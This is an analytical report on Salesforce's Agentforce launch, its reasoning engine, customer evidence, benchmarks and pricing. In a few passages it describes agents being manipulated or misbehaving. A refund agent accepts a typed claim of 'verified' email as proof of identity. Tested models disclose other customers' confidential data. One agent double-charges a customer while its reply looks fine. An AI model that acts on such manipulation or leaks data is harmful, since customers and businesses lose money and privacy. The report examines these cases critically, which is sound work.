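# Salesforce's Agentforce launch at Dreamforce 2024 and the digital labor pitch

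## What Salesforce announced and how industry analysts received it

Agentforce is a suite of AI agents, with tools for building more of them, that the American software company Salesforce launched in September 2024. Salesforce mainly sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to record their dealings with customers, from sales calls to complaints. Goldman (2024), in *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents*, put the company's annual revenue at $38 billion and its staff at 75,000. Salesforce has traditionally sold its software by the seat, with one licence for each human user, so a product that does some of those users' work was both promising and awkward for it to sell.

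An older chatbot matches a question to a scripted reply. A copilot uses a language model to draft or suggest something when a person asks, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent chooses steps toward a goal and carries them out. If a diner complains to a booking service that her loyalty points have vanished, the chatbot sends her a help article, and the copilot drafts an answer for an employee to check. The agent looks up her account, finds that the points have expired, tells her so, and restores them if the company allows it. Forrester's *Salesforce Dreams Of The Agentic Enterprise* (2025) similarly defines an agent as an AI application that performs tasks and makes decisions autonomously on behalf of a company or a person.

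Marc Benioff, Salesforce's co-founder and chief executive, described Agentforce to investors at length on August 28, 2024, during the earnings call for the second quarter of fiscal 2025, which ended on July 31 (Salesforce, 2024). Goldman counted 39 mentions of Agentforce on the call. Salesforce (2024) published the launch release on September 12. Dreamforce, the company's annual conference in San Francisco, ran from September 17 to 19 and drew more than 45,000 people on site, according to *Salesforce Dreamforce 2024*, a review by the market research firm IDC.

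Benioff wanted customers to leave the conference with their own agents. Salesforce's *The Future Is Here* (2024) puts the number created there at more than 10,000. A customer described a use case in an app on Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service, and a language model turned the description into an agent within minutes. Salesforce called the result a prototype, which the customer could keep testing after the conference. The figure therefore mostly measures how many people tried the demonstration. Six weeks later, when Salesforce (2024) announced that the product was on general sale, it repeated the figure without the word "prototype".

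Sources differ on the day Agentforce went on general sale. Salesforce's September release set the date for October 25, but Benioff later told investors it was October 24, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Salesforce, Inc. FQ3 2025 Earnings Call* (2024). Sales probably opened on one of those two days, shortly before Salesforce announced general availability on October 29. In September, Salesforce had promised Agentforce "for Service and Sales", but the October announcement listed only the customer service agent and the tool for building agents as generally available.

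### What was in the package

The September release named eight ready-made agents:

- **Service Agent**, for customer inquiries, in place of a scripted chatbot
- **Sales Development Representative**, which answers prospective buyers' questions and books meetings
- **Sales Coach**, with which salespeople rehearse a pitch for a particular deal
- **Merchant**, which helps the staff of online shops with promotions and product descriptions
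- **Buyer**, which helps business customers find, order and track products
- **Personal Shopper**, which recommends products to consumers
- **Campaign Optimizer**, for planning and adjusting marketing campaigns
- **Agentforce (formerly Einstein Copilot)**, an assistant for a company's own employees

Companies that want a different agent can build one in Agent Builder. The customer defines a topic, or job for the agent, writes instructions in ordinary language, and assembles a library of actions the agent can choose from. Many of these actions already exist in the customer's Salesforce system as automated workflows or code. The customer can then see the agent's plan and test its answers before deploying it.

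Agentforce draws its facts largely from Data Cloud (renamed Data 360 in 2025), a Salesforce product that brings together a company's customer data, including data that stays in other vendors' systems. Benioff told investors in August that Agentforce would run without Data Cloud but would be much more accurate with it, according to AlphaStreet's *Salesforce, Inc. (CRM) Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Salesforce also announced a partner network, through which Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Workday and others would supply more than 20 further agents and actions. Much of this was not yet available. IBM, for instance, "plans to provide" a sales agent.

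Agentforce combined components that Salesforce described as new with existing products. Salesforce called the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which interprets a request and plans the response, "all-new", and later used the same phrase for Agent Builder. Some of the underlying technology came from Airkit, a start-up that Salesforce had bought in 2023. The package also included two existing products, Data Cloud and Prompt Builder, a tool for customizing prompts. Brian Millham, the chief operating officer, had already named the aircraft maker Bombardier as a Prompt Builder user on the August call. Salesforce also renamed and upgraded Einstein Copilot. It wrote that the assistant could now plan and act but still called it "assistive", and an assistant that helps employees with specific tasks is close to what others meant by a copilot.

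### Autonomy within limits

Salesforce's central claim was that these agents work by themselves. In its September release, the company contrasted them with "now-outdated" copilots and chatbots, and promised that Agentforce would plan any task and carry it out without requiring human intervention, like a self-driving car. On a call in August, Benioff had also compared Agentforce to Waymo, the driverless taxi service in San Francisco, but he made the weaker claim that it could plan and reason with "minimal human input".

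The release had its own qualifications, in the same paragraph as the car. The agent works within guardrails that the customer sets, and "when desired" it passes the conversation to an employee, with a summary and a recommendation. Taken together with the way Agent Builder works, this gives the claim a narrower meaning. People decide beforehand which subjects the agent may handle and which actions it may take; the agent then picks among those actions without asking anyone. That is a real difference from a copilot. It is also a long way short of "any task". (Driverless taxis keep to an area that their operator has mapped, so the comparison is a better one than Salesforce perhaps intended.)

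Computer Weekly's *Dreamforce 2024* (2024) describes a keynote demonstration for the department store Saks in which an agent called Sophie looked up a wealthy customer's past purchases and invited her to a private event at the store. When the customer asked for style tips for a date, the guardrails did not let Sophie give fashion advice, and actors playing Saks employees took over.

Autonomy, for Salesforce, also meant that an agent could start work without a person asking, triggered by a change in the data, a business rule or a signal from another system. The customer cases that Salesforce described most fully at launch, the publisher Wiley and the restaurant booking service OpenTable, show little of this, because in both the work starts when a customer gets in touch.

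### The customer evidence

Salesforce's main customer example was Wiley, a textbook seller whose service department has to take on extra people each autumn when students return. On August 28, Benioff told investors that Wiley had seen a 50% increase in case resolution with a first version of Agentforce. The release two weeks later gave the figure as "over 40%", as did Kevin Quigley, a Wiley manager. Salesforce did not explain the difference. The lower figure is the one to use because a named person at the customer stated it.

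The 40% improvement is hard to interpret because Salesforce did not give the resolution rate of Wiley's previous chatbot, the basis for the comparison. The new rate would be 28 inquiries per hundred if the old chatbot resolved 20, but 70 if it resolved 50. Salesforce said in its customer story on Wiley that the gain came in the first few weeks of use and that Wiley was still running a pilot. Those weeks fell in the back-to-school rush, when an unusually large share of inquiries may have been simple ones about getting into an account. The agent answered questions using Wiley's knowledge base, fixed account access problems and reset passwords, but sent students with registration or payment problems elsewhere for help. On the December earnings call, Benioff named password resets as the kind of mundane job that the old chatbots used to do.

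The Wiley story also includes a 213% return on investment, in the same sentence as the 40% figure. That return came from an earlier product, Service Cloud with Salesforce's Einstein AI, which had helped Wiley train seasonal staff faster, so it is not evidence about Agentforce.

Benioff's larger figures came from trials. He told investors that two companies, which he did not name, were using Agentforce to resolve most inquiries. One of the world's largest healthcare companies, with 20 million consumers in the United States, was resolving more than 90% of patient inquiries, and a very large media company was resolving 90% of inquiries from its employees and customers. He also claimed 90% case resolution for customers of a second version of the product, including Royal Bank of Canada and the payroll company ADP. He repeated the claim about ADP to the broadcaster CNBC, according to *Salesforce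 CEO Marc Benioff says Microsoft Copilot has disappointed many customers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). None of the 90% figures appears in the September release, which gives only one measured customer result, from Wiley.

Salesforce did not state a baseline, the number of cases or a definition of "resolved" for the Wiley figure or the 90% figures, whether on the call, in the two releases or in the Wiley story. The definition matters most because a company can count a case as resolved either when the customer confirms that the problem is gone or when the conversation ends without an employee having to step in. The second method, which the industry calls deflection, also counts customers who gave up. Benioff spoke of both resolution and deflection on the August call, and when Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley referred to "90% deflection rates" in the first question, nobody corrected him.

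The other customers mostly offered hopes rather than results. Goldman reported that a few dozen companies were testing the product in early September. OpenTable saw "incredible potential", and Saks believed the agents could "make a real impact". By late October, OpenTable said it could now automate tasks involving reservation changes and loyalty points. It noted the value of saving two minutes on a ten-minute call but did not claim to have measured such a saving. Heathrow Airport credited Salesforce's AI platform with helping to raise its digital revenue by over 30%, but it was only testing Agentforce at that point and expected to introduce it in booking and service over the next year or two. At the following year's Dreamforce, Forrester still found that the keynote's case studies lacked details on metrics and returns.

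### "DIY" AI and Clippy

Benioff argued that companies were wasting money on building AI themselves, which he called "DIY", and should buy it from Salesforce instead. On the August call, he described meeting customers who had spent millions of dollars training their own models and were proud to be resolving between 10% and 40% of inquiries. He told them Salesforce could resolve more than 90% with no training. His explanation was that an agent needs a company's customer records, business rules and access permissions, which a Salesforce customer already keeps in Salesforce. This is plausible, but his comparison relies on incomplete trial figures.

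Benioff blamed Microsoft for encouraging the do-it-yourself approach and attacked its Copilot, which puts OpenAI's language models into Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software. In August he said that Copilot had disappointed "so many customers" with its accuracy. At Dreamforce he called it the new Clippy, after the animated paper clip that offered unwanted advice to Microsoft Office users in the 1990s. Rogelberg (2024), in *Marc Benioff blasts Microsoft's Copilot AI tool as the next 'Clippy'*, pointed out that the criticism served Salesforce's interests. In an October 17 post, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, Benioff wrote that Copilot "just doesn't work" and cited the research firm Gartner on leaks of customers' data.

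Jared Spataro, Microsoft's vice president for AI at work, answered the first attack. In CRN's *Salesforce’s Benioff Says Microsoft AI ‘Has Disappointed So Many Customers’* (2024), he said the company was hearing "something quite different" from its customers. He said the number of Copilot customers had grown by over 60% in a quarter and daily users had more than doubled. These figures show that companies were buying Copilot and people were using it, but they don't measure its accuracy, which Benioff had criticized without offering a measurement either. Another Microsoft executive, Charles Lamanna, later disputed the idea that Microsoft had only copilots to sell. Windows Central quoted him as saying that 100,000 organizations had used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to create agents by October 2024.

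TechTarget's *Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot AI battle heats up* noted that the two products were never very alike, since Microsoft's served office workers in general and Salesforce's served sales, service and marketing. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, agreed with Benioff that copilots didn't work very well and that few customers were deploying them. She also saw the quarrel as partly marketing, saying that without aggressive marketing claims "it wouldn't be Dreamforce". Salesforce had been selling its own copilot until that month, and on the call where Benioff first criticized Microsoft's, Millham praised Bombardier's use of Einstein Copilot.

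### What the industry analysts made of it

Industry analysts advise companies on which software to buy, and many of their firms also work for the vendors. *AI Takes Center Stage* (2024), from the newsletter The AI Economy, reported what two analysts hoped to hear at the conference. Its writer disclosed that Salesforce was paying his expenses at the event. Wettemann wanted evidence of value that a customer's managers could take to their own bosses. Liz Miller of Constellation Research wanted products that people could use immediately, and recalled that analysts used to joke that what Salesforce announced would arrive in five years. Salesforce did well on Miller's point, at least with the Service Agent, which went on sale about six weeks after the announcement.

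Miller's colleague Doug Henschen gave the most favourable independent assessment. In Constellation Research's *Salesforce Dreamforce 2024* (2024), he found Benioff's argument for building agents on Salesforce's own software "pretty compelling" because the data and business logic were already there. He advised scepticism about results, though, and expected customers to experiment and learn more about costs before going further. Martin Schneider, also of Constellation, thought Salesforce might be moving too fast in switching every Einstein Copilot customer to Agentforce, since some were still trying to deploy their first AI tools.

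In *Dreamforce Announcements Focus on AI, Agentforce, and Cloud Enhancements*, written for the Futurum Group, Nashawaty and Kirkpatrick (2024) more bluntly called the launch an "enhancement and re-branding" of Salesforce's copilot technology, though they liked its openness to other vendors' systems. Their main worry was the return on investment, because customers would get the most from agents that ran across several Salesforce products, and paying for several products is a large recurring expense. Futurum disclosed that it does or has done business with companies named in the article. The analysts also described the ready-made agents as "available today", a month before any of them was on general sale.

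Salesforce's September release quoted Ritu Jyoti, an IDC vice president, calling Agentforce "a promising suite of tools". In IDC's own review, Alan Webber wrote that "we are still very early in going down this road". The two statements are compatible, but Salesforce chose which one went into the release. Salesforce also quoted Wettemann, whose comment on "exponential growth" appeared in the October release. The 213% return at Wiley comes from a Valoir case study that Salesforce gives prospective customers on a page titled *Cut costs, power productivity, and maximize your ROI*. Wettemann's remarks to reporters were much more restrained than her remarks in the release, and are probably the better guide to her opinion.

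In Computer Weekly's *Benioff's Agentforce gambit might just work* (2024), Brian McKenna, an analyst at TechTarget's Enterprise Strategy Group, saw "a tension, if not a contradiction" between attacking do-it-yourself AI and urging customers to build agents by the million. Benioff had partly answered this in August, when he conceded that customers would still build and fine-tune models and write their own prompts, but "in our platform". Benioff's objection was therefore to building outside Salesforce. Customers using Agent Builder still have to write the instructions, choose the actions and check whether the agent gets things right.

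McKenna nevertheless thought the gambit might work, and he had survey evidence. His firm had polled 832 respondents worldwide, and 54% said they were more likely than not to consider a supplier that builds AI into its existing products, as Salesforce was doing. They were less sure about agents, which 20% planned to use extensively and another 47% were considering for specific jobs. The article disclosed that the firm's analysts have business relationships with vendors.

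## How the Atlas Reasoning Engine was said to work, and what tests show

Salesforce's case for autonomous agents rested on the Atlas Reasoning Engine, the software that sends a customer's request to a language model and acts on the response. According to Salesforce's September 2024 release, Atlas evaluates the request and refines it for clarity, retrieves the most relevant data, builds a plan, refines the plan to fit the data, and carries it out. Salesforce also noted, next to the price, that some components of the engine, which it did not name, would launch only in February 2025, months after Agentforce went on sale.

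The retrieval step uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model alone answers from what it learned in training, which would not include a change a shop made to its returns policy last week. With RAG, the software first searches the company's own documents and copies the best passages into the model's prompt, and the model writes its answer from those. In a December 2024 article, Salesforce wrote that Atlas also ranks the retrieved passages, answers only from the relevant ones and assesses the quality of its own response.

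Salesforce called this "System 2" reasoning at inference time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularized the contrast between quick, instinctive thinking (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Inference time is when a model is being used rather than trained. So the phrase means that the software does extra work on each request, such as rewording the question or checking a draft, before it replies. A buyer can't tell from this description how often the answers are right.

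### From request to action

About a year later, Salesforce explained the original engine more fully because the company was about to replace it. Salesforce's *Doomprompting Won’t Get You Predictable AI Agents* describes Atlas as a planner in the style of ReAct, a method in which a model reasons about the situation, takes one action, reads the result and reasons again. For each request, fixed rules remove the topics that do not apply, and the model picks the closest match from the rest. Rules then narrow that topic's list of actions, and the model picks one. Atlas runs the action, adds the result to the conversation and prompts the model for the next step, until it has enough information to reply. According to a 2026 Salesforce article for software architects, even a simple exchange took at least three calls to the model, and longer tasks took five or more.

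Atlas's model chose one step at a time, which differs somewhat from the release's description of refining a plan and then executing it. This was probably better than the approach of Einstein Copilot, the assistant that Agentforce replaced. Gupta explains in *How the Atlas Reasoning Engine Powers Agentforce* that Copilot used chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model wrote out a sequence of steps in advance and the software ran them one by one. If the plan was wrong, Copilot could not ask the user to redirect it, and users could not add useful information as the conversation went on. Atlas can stop in the middle of a task to ask for clarification, according to Salesforce's training page *Discover the Atlas Reasoning Engine*.

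An administrator steers this loop with the topics, instructions and actions in Agent Builder. An action is a single task, such as querying a record or writing an email (Stack Overflow, *A deep dive into building an agent framework for Salesforce*, 2025). Winkelmeyer's *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (2025) gives the example of a weather forecast topic. Its instructions are to call a forecast action with the user's city and country, mention the forecast's confidence level, and avoid discussing the current weather.

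An agent can take only the actions on its list. TechInformed reported that at Dreamforce 2024 the Saks agent could not sort out an order that didn't fit, because it lacked permission to offer other delivery dates or collection points. The instructions are a weaker limit because they are only text in the model's prompt, which the model may not follow.

Phil Mui, a senior vice president at Salesforce AI Research, described the underlying design in a December 2024 interview. Nyberg and Mui's *Inside the Brain of Agentforce* divides an agent into state (its memory of the user and of past interactions), flow (the logic that determines the next step) and side effects (the changes it makes, such as updating a record). Five attributes define each agent: its role, the data it can read, the actions it can take, its guardrails, and the channel it works in. Salesforce's engineers set these in YAML files,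 which are plain-text lists of settings, so they need not write new code for every agent. The engine's modules communicate through events. When something happens, one module publishes a message and any module subscribed to such messages responds, so engineers can replace one, such as the retrieval module, without changing the others.

Mui described state as both short-term and long-term memory. But in the 2026 article for architects, Salesforce wrote that the previous version had "no persistent state" and could lose details a customer had already given. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though Mui may have been describing the research version or components that were still to come.

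### A question about loyalty points

OpenTable's agent for diners is a small example of the loop. It draws on 1,500 knowledge articles, and diners can use it without logging in, according to Salesforce's *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce*. In an invented conversation, a diner asks when her points expire, and then asks, "What about in Mexico?" The steps marked "inferred" are reconstructed from Salesforce's general descriptions.

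1. The model matches the question to a topic. Salesforce documents this step; that OpenTable has a topic for points policy is inferred.
2. Atlas rewords the question as something like "When do OpenTable points expire?" Salesforce documents the step, and the wording is inferred.
3. Atlas searches the articles and puts the best passages into the prompt (documented).
4. The model has what it needs, so it writes a reply and takes no other action (inferred).
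5. The follow-up arrives. "What about in Mexico?" is useless as a search query, so Atlas has to combine it with the earlier question (inferred, though Salesforce does state that Atlas uses the conversation so far).
6. Atlas searches again, this time for a rule about Mexico, and the model answers from what it finds (inferred).

This could easily go wrong at the follow-up. AwardWallet's *Do OpenTable Points Expire* lists Mexico among the places where diners can earn points but not redeem them. An agent that repeated only the expiry rule might be correct and still mislead somebody who hoped to spend her points in Mexico City. Old documents are another hazard, because RAG makes a model answer from the company's documents. For example, the reward terms on OpenTable's Mexican site include a rule for points collected before March 31, 2018, which expired in 2021.

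If the diner then asks for her balance, the agent can't look it up because it can't identify her. OpenTable plans to add a login. For now, a request to add missing points goes to an employee, with a transcript.

### The accuracy claims

Nyberg and Mui wrote that early pilots of Atlas had shown twice the response relevance and 33% more end-to-end accuracy in customer service than competitors' products and customers' in-house systems. In its own article that month, Salesforce repeated both figures but compared Atlas only with the in-house systems.

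The figures are marketing, and a buyer could not have checked them, because neither account names a competitor, describes the test questions or explains how anyone measured relevance or accuracy. The "33%" is also unclear, since accuracy increases by a third whether it rises from 60% to 80% or from 30% to 40%. The doubling may come largely from one customer, an unnamed travel and entertainment company whose relevance scores nearly doubled. Its previous system, built with OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, had scored poorly, and a low score is much easier to double than a high one. Salesforce also cited hallucination rates (how often a chatbot gives plausible but false answers) of 3% to 27% for commercial chatbots, but gave no rate for Atlas.

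### What Salesforce's researchers found in 2025

Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues at Salesforce published a far more informative test, *CRMArena-Pro*, in May 2025. They filled two Salesforce systems with synthetic records for two imaginary companies, one selling to businesses and one to consumers. For each company, they wrote 100 queries for each of 19 tasks, such as routing a support case or spotting an invalid product configuration in a quote. In the single-turn version, the agent gets the whole request at once. In the multi-turn version, another language model plays a user who gives out the details bit by bit, so the agent has to ask for them.

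The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, but not Agentforce. The models worked in a ReAct loop and queried a real Salesforce system, so the set-up was rather like the original Atlas without the topics and ready-made actions a customer would add. The scores are therefore evidence about the kind of model Agentforce relied on, not about the product.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its success rate fell from 58.3% in single-turn tasks to 30.0% in multi-turn tasks at the consumer company, and from 54.1% to 35.1% at the business company. The paper's headline drop, from about 58% to about 35%, compares the single-turn result at the consumer company with the multi-turn result at the business company. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months before the Agentforce launch, succeeded in less than 30% of even the single-turn tasks. The researchers read 20 of Gemini's failures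 and found nine in which it had not collected all the information it needed.

Huang and colleagues also asked the agents for information they should refuse to give, such as other customers' order details. With the standard prompt, every model refused less than 3% of the time. An explicit instruction to protect confidential data raised Gemini's refusal rate to 24.2% in single-turn tests, while its success rate on two ordinary customer-facing tasks dropped from 38.8% to 33.1%. A company would do better not to give the agent access to such data.

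### Putting rules back in

In October 2025, Salesforce announced a new version of the engine that leaves fewer decisions to the model. Its main addition is Agent Script, a language for writing agents that mixes ordinary instructions with fixed logic, such as "if the customer has no order number, ask for one". The software converts the script into a graph of steps and permitted transitions. Atlas follows the graph, runs the fixed steps as code and calls the model for steps that need judgment or language. Salesforce calls this "hybrid reasoning". Winkelmeyer announced a pilot and a public beta for November, and general availability followed in February 2026. Salesforce has since renamed topics "subagents".

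Salesforce illustrates the change with a bank transfer. The script checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, and compares the amount with a limit. Until every check passes, the transfer action does not appear on the model's list, so no clever wording can persuade the model to use it. If the amount is too high, the model explains the options, one of which is to split the transfer. (As limits go, this one does not sound very strict.)

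The reasons Salesforce gave amount to a critique of the engine it had launched a year earlier. The company wrote in the *Doomprompting* article that an agent might follow an instruction 95% of the time, but that a 5% failure rate is unacceptable for order returns. The 95% figure appears to be an illustration rather than a measurement. If it were accurate, an agent with five such instructions would follow all of them only 77% of the time, assuming independent failures. Salesforce also said that repeated calls to the model made agents slow, and that a company could not show an auditor it had followed a set procedure because the same request could take a different route each time.

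Another problem was "drift". In *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui gives the example of a home builder's agent helping a customer fill in an inquiry form. The customer asks about the weather in Austin, and the agent loses track of the form. Mui concluded that "LLM [large language model] reasoning alone cannot carry enterprise load".

In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui recalls that in early 2025 an engineer testing a refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email". The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. The new design blocks the refund step until a verification function returns success. Mui also writes that Salesforce's early implementations, like most early systems, prompted a leading model, added retrieved context and returned an answer. In December 2024, Salesforce had dismissed do-it-yourself assistants as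 thin veneers over language models. Mui may have meant prototypes and not the product on sale, but Salesforce's early implementations were evidently closer to those assistants than its marketing suggested.

The Information reported that executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." Morgan's *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* reports that Salesforce called this framing an oversimplification. Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up* (2025) maintains that fixed logic "isn't a step back". That is fair as engineering, since a language model shouldn't decide whether a customer has proved her identity, but it is still a step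 back from the launch claim that Atlas could plan and execute any task.

None of these accounts gives an error rate before and after the change. *Are Agentforce Agents as Powerful as Salesforce Claims?* (Semjonova, 2025) offers a little evidence from a hands-on trial of live agents before the new engine's general release. The Williams-Sonoma agent suggested suitable Dutch ovens but could not put one in the basket, and it offered to pass delivery questions to an employee. This was one reporter's visit, and the limits may have come from how the retailer set up its agent.

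### The 2026 results

The CRMArena-Pro scores are now out of date because the models have improved so much. In October 2026, Salesforce researchers Banerjee, Lan and Cao tested sixteen models on 555 multi-turn tasks in *CRM-Agent-Bench*. They checked what each agent did to the records as well as what it told the user. In one trial, an agent charged a customer $15.50 twice. Its reply looked fine, and only a check of the loyalty balance, which had doubled, revealed the mistake.

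Success rates ranged from 64.32% to 83.60%, with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scoring highest. The tasks differ from those of 2025, so the rise from 35% is not an exact measure of progress, but it is far too large for the change in tasks alone to explain. Judging four of the systems by their replies alone would have overstated their success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points, which is a reason for caution about any resolution rate that counts only how conversations end. On the 165 tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. Customer support, the job for which Salesforce first sold Agentforce, was the hardest area by a wide margin, with an average of 56.35% and a top score of 68%.

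Banerjee and colleagues ran the models in their own reference agent, so this was not a test of Agentforce either. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing Agentforce. It evaluates Koa, a model that Salesforce trained for production use, starting from an open Nvidia model and using simulated conversations it generated from Agent Script. On a separate set of 97 tasks, confusingly named CRMAgentBench, Koa succeeded in 87%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 91%, about four more tasks, and the older GPT-4.1 reached 82%.

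The same researchers also used an internal benchmark meant to reflect Salesforce's production use, in which people labelled the correct tool calls. Koa chose the right tool and filled in the right details 84.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% for GPT-5.5.

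## The price of $2 per conversation, investors' doubts and the revenue since

If an agent resolves most of a company's customer inquiries, the company needs fewer service employees and therefore fewer Salesforce seats. Keith Weiss of Morgan Stanley raised this on the August 28, 2024 earnings call. He said investors were going to worry about seat numbers and asked how pricing would change to let Salesforce keep its share of the value. Benioff had given an example a few minutes earlier, when he said that Wiley no longer had to bring in "a bunch of gig workers" for the back-to-school rush. Each of those workers would presumably have needed a licence.

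Benioff replied that Salesforce would charge for agents by consumption, at "about $2 per conversation", according to AlphaStreet's transcript. Salesforce already charged by use for Data Cloud, its online shop software and its marketing email. He called agents "a very high margin opportunity". He also said Salesforce might sell credits instead, which it began to do the following May.

Brian Millham, the chief operating officer, added that customers look at the "all-in cost" of running a call center. Most of that cost is wages, and software is a small part. An agent priced against wages can therefore bring Salesforce far more revenue than the seat it replaces. In 2024, the Enterprise edition of Salesforce's customer service software had a list price of $165 per user per month, about the same as 83 agent conversations at $2 each. An employee who handles 50 conversations a day would reach that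 number on the second day. On these assumptions, Salesforce could lose the seat and still earn much more, if customers paid the list price and didn't take the work to a cheaper vendor.

Kash Rangan of Goldman Sachs returned to the subject, asking whether AI would make people so productive that companies needed fewer of them, or might help Salesforce sell more seats. Benioff answered with two customer stories and did not say what would happen to seats. One story, about a healthcare company whose patients ask the agent about their lab results, suggests new revenue, because Salesforce's software had not handled that work before. In the other, Benioff had promised the head of a computer hardware company that Salesforce would make its sales and service "agent first" and turn the company into a "margin machine", which seems hard to do without employing fewer people.

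### What $2 bought

Salesforce charged for each conversation between a customer and an agent, not for each message, and a conversation could last up to 24 hours. The charge was the same whether or not the agent solved the problem. At the list price of $2, a company with 350 conversations a day would pay $700 a day, or about $255,000 a year, before any volume discount.

The research firm Gartner estimated in 2019 that a contact by phone, live chat or email cost a company $8.01 on average. At that rate, 350 contacts handled by employees cost about $2,800 a day, four times the price of the agent. But the agent doesn't resolve every inquiry, and when it hands one over, the company pays for both the conversation and the employee. The expected cost of a contact is then $2 plus $8.01 multiplied by the share that employees still have to handle:

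- If the agent resolves 90%, as Benioff said it did in some trials, a contact costs $2.80 and the company saves 65%.
- If it resolves half, a contact costs about $6 and the company saves 25%.
- If it resolves a quarter, the saving disappears.

The price of $2 per conversation was attractive at the resolution rates Benioff quoted, but much less attractive at the rates of 10% to 40% he attributed to companies that had built their own models.

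The calculation also somewhat favors the agent. Agents can resolve mostly easy inquiries, which take an employee less time than average, and a company saves money only if it then pays for fewer hours of work. Setting up the agent and buying Data Cloud cost extra. On the other hand, wages have risen since 2019, which increases the potential savings. For the simplest requests, the alternative to an agent may be self-service, such as a customer finding the answer on a website. Gartner put the cost of a self-service contact at about 10 cents, so $2 is expensive for a password reset that a web page could have handled.

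### The trouble with a flat price

A single price per conversation is easy to understand, but a company pays the same for a question about opening hours as for a long exchange in which the agent changes an order, issues a refund and updates three records. Companies whose customers mostly ask simple questions have good reason to object.

The bill was also hard to predict because it depended on how often customers got in touch. If an airline has a day of cancelled flights, it pays for many more conversations when it is already losing money. Under per-seat pricing, a surge in customer contact does not raise the software bill.

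The price was even less suited to agents that employees use. Five short conversations each working day would cost about $210 a month per employee, more than the Enterprise licence. Charging per conversation also gave Salesforce no obvious way to bill for agents that start work without anyone contacting them.

### Paying by the action

In May 2025, Salesforce introduced Flex Credits, which customers buy in packs of 100,000 for $500 (Salesforce, 2025). Each action uses 20 credits, which cost 10 cents, so 20 actions cost as much as one conversation. Customers could still pay $2 per conversation, and those with the Enterprise edition or above could get one pack of credits free.

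For the company with 350 conversations a day, the bill now depends on how many actions the agent takes. It falls from $700 a day to $105 if each conversation takes three actions, but rises to $1,050 if each takes 30. Most customer service conversations are probably closer to three actions than to 30, so the change was a large price cut for simple work.

Flex Credits deal well with the complaint about trivial requests, and they let Salesforce charge for agents that work without a conversation. They do less to make costs predictable. The original Atlas engine could take different steps each time it handled the same request, so the cost could presumably vary too. An unnecessary step adds 10 cents, and the customer doesn't decide whether the agent takes it. Salesforce responded with the Digital Wallet, which tracks a company's credit use and forecasts its future needs, helping managers anticipate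 a large bill.

Salesforce responded to the objection about employees by returning to per-user pricing, less than a year after Benioff had presented consumption as the way to charge for agents. It announced licences and add-ons that gave unmetered use of agents serving employees for a fixed monthly price per user, and promised them for the summer. In the release, Sheryl Kingstone of the research firm 451 Research said that most businesses still preferred to buy technology by licence, though more of them wanted prices tied to outcomes.

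The third change, the Flex Agreement, is the most relevant to Weiss's question. It lets a customer convert user licences into Flex Credits, or credits into licences, as its needs change. Patrick Moorhead of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, also quoted in the release, liked being able to swap "unused licenses" for credits. This helps customers that have bought too many seats, but it helps Salesforce at least as much, because a company that replaces ten service employees with an agent can spend the money on Agentforce instead of cancelling ten licences.

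By late 2026, Salesforce was selling Agentforce in four ways: per user, per agent, by consumption and by outcome. The choice mostly determines who carries the risk. With a price per user or per agent, the customer knows the bill but may pay for software that nobody uses. With consumption pricing, the customer pays for the agent's work whether or not it succeeds. Outcome pricing moves the risk of failed work to Salesforce, but the contract then has to define the outcome. Salesforce did not define "resolved" in 2024, and under outcome pricing that definition would determine how much the customer owes.

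### What stock analysts expected

Most of the stock analysts who commented on Agentforce were in no hurry to add revenue from it to their forecasts. RBC, the investment bank, called Salesforce's AI strategy underwhelming and said it would wait before assuming meaningful revenue. Its parent, Royal Bank of Canada, was one of the trial customers Benioff had named. Loop Capital stayed neutral until it saw evidence. The brokerage Wedbush was favorable.

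Salesforce's own forecast gave the cautious analysts some support. On the August call, Amy Weaver, the chief financial officer, kept the revenue forecast for the fiscal year at $37.7 billion to $38 billion. The company evidently did not expect Agentforce, which Benioff described as his "singular focus", to add much revenue before February 2025.

### What Agentforce has earned

Salesforce reports Agentforce's results as annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription and usage contracts in force at a given date. Faisal (2026) writes in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters* that the company published a separate Agentforce figure in each of the four quarters to July 2026. The table below shows three of them. Its last column divides ARR by four to estimate what the contracts would bring in over a quarter, and compares that with the company's total revenue.

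| Quarter ended | Agentforce ARR | Total revenue in the quarter | Agentforce's approximate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | over $0.5 billion | $10.3 billion | 1.2% |
| April 2026 | about $1.2 billion | about $11.1 billion | 2.7% |
| July 2026 | about $1.5 billion | $11.3 billion | 3.3% |
| October 2026 | none published | $11.6 billion | – |

The first ARR figure comes from Quartz and the other two from Faisal. Faisal also says the total passed $1 billion in August 2026, which can't be right if it was already $1.2 billion in April. The total revenue figures come from Salesforce (2025) for October 2025, Insider Monkey's *Salesforce (CRM) Grew Agentforce and Data 360 ARR More Than 200%* for July 2026, and Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026) for October 2026. The April figure is Salesforce's full-year forecast minus the other three quarters.

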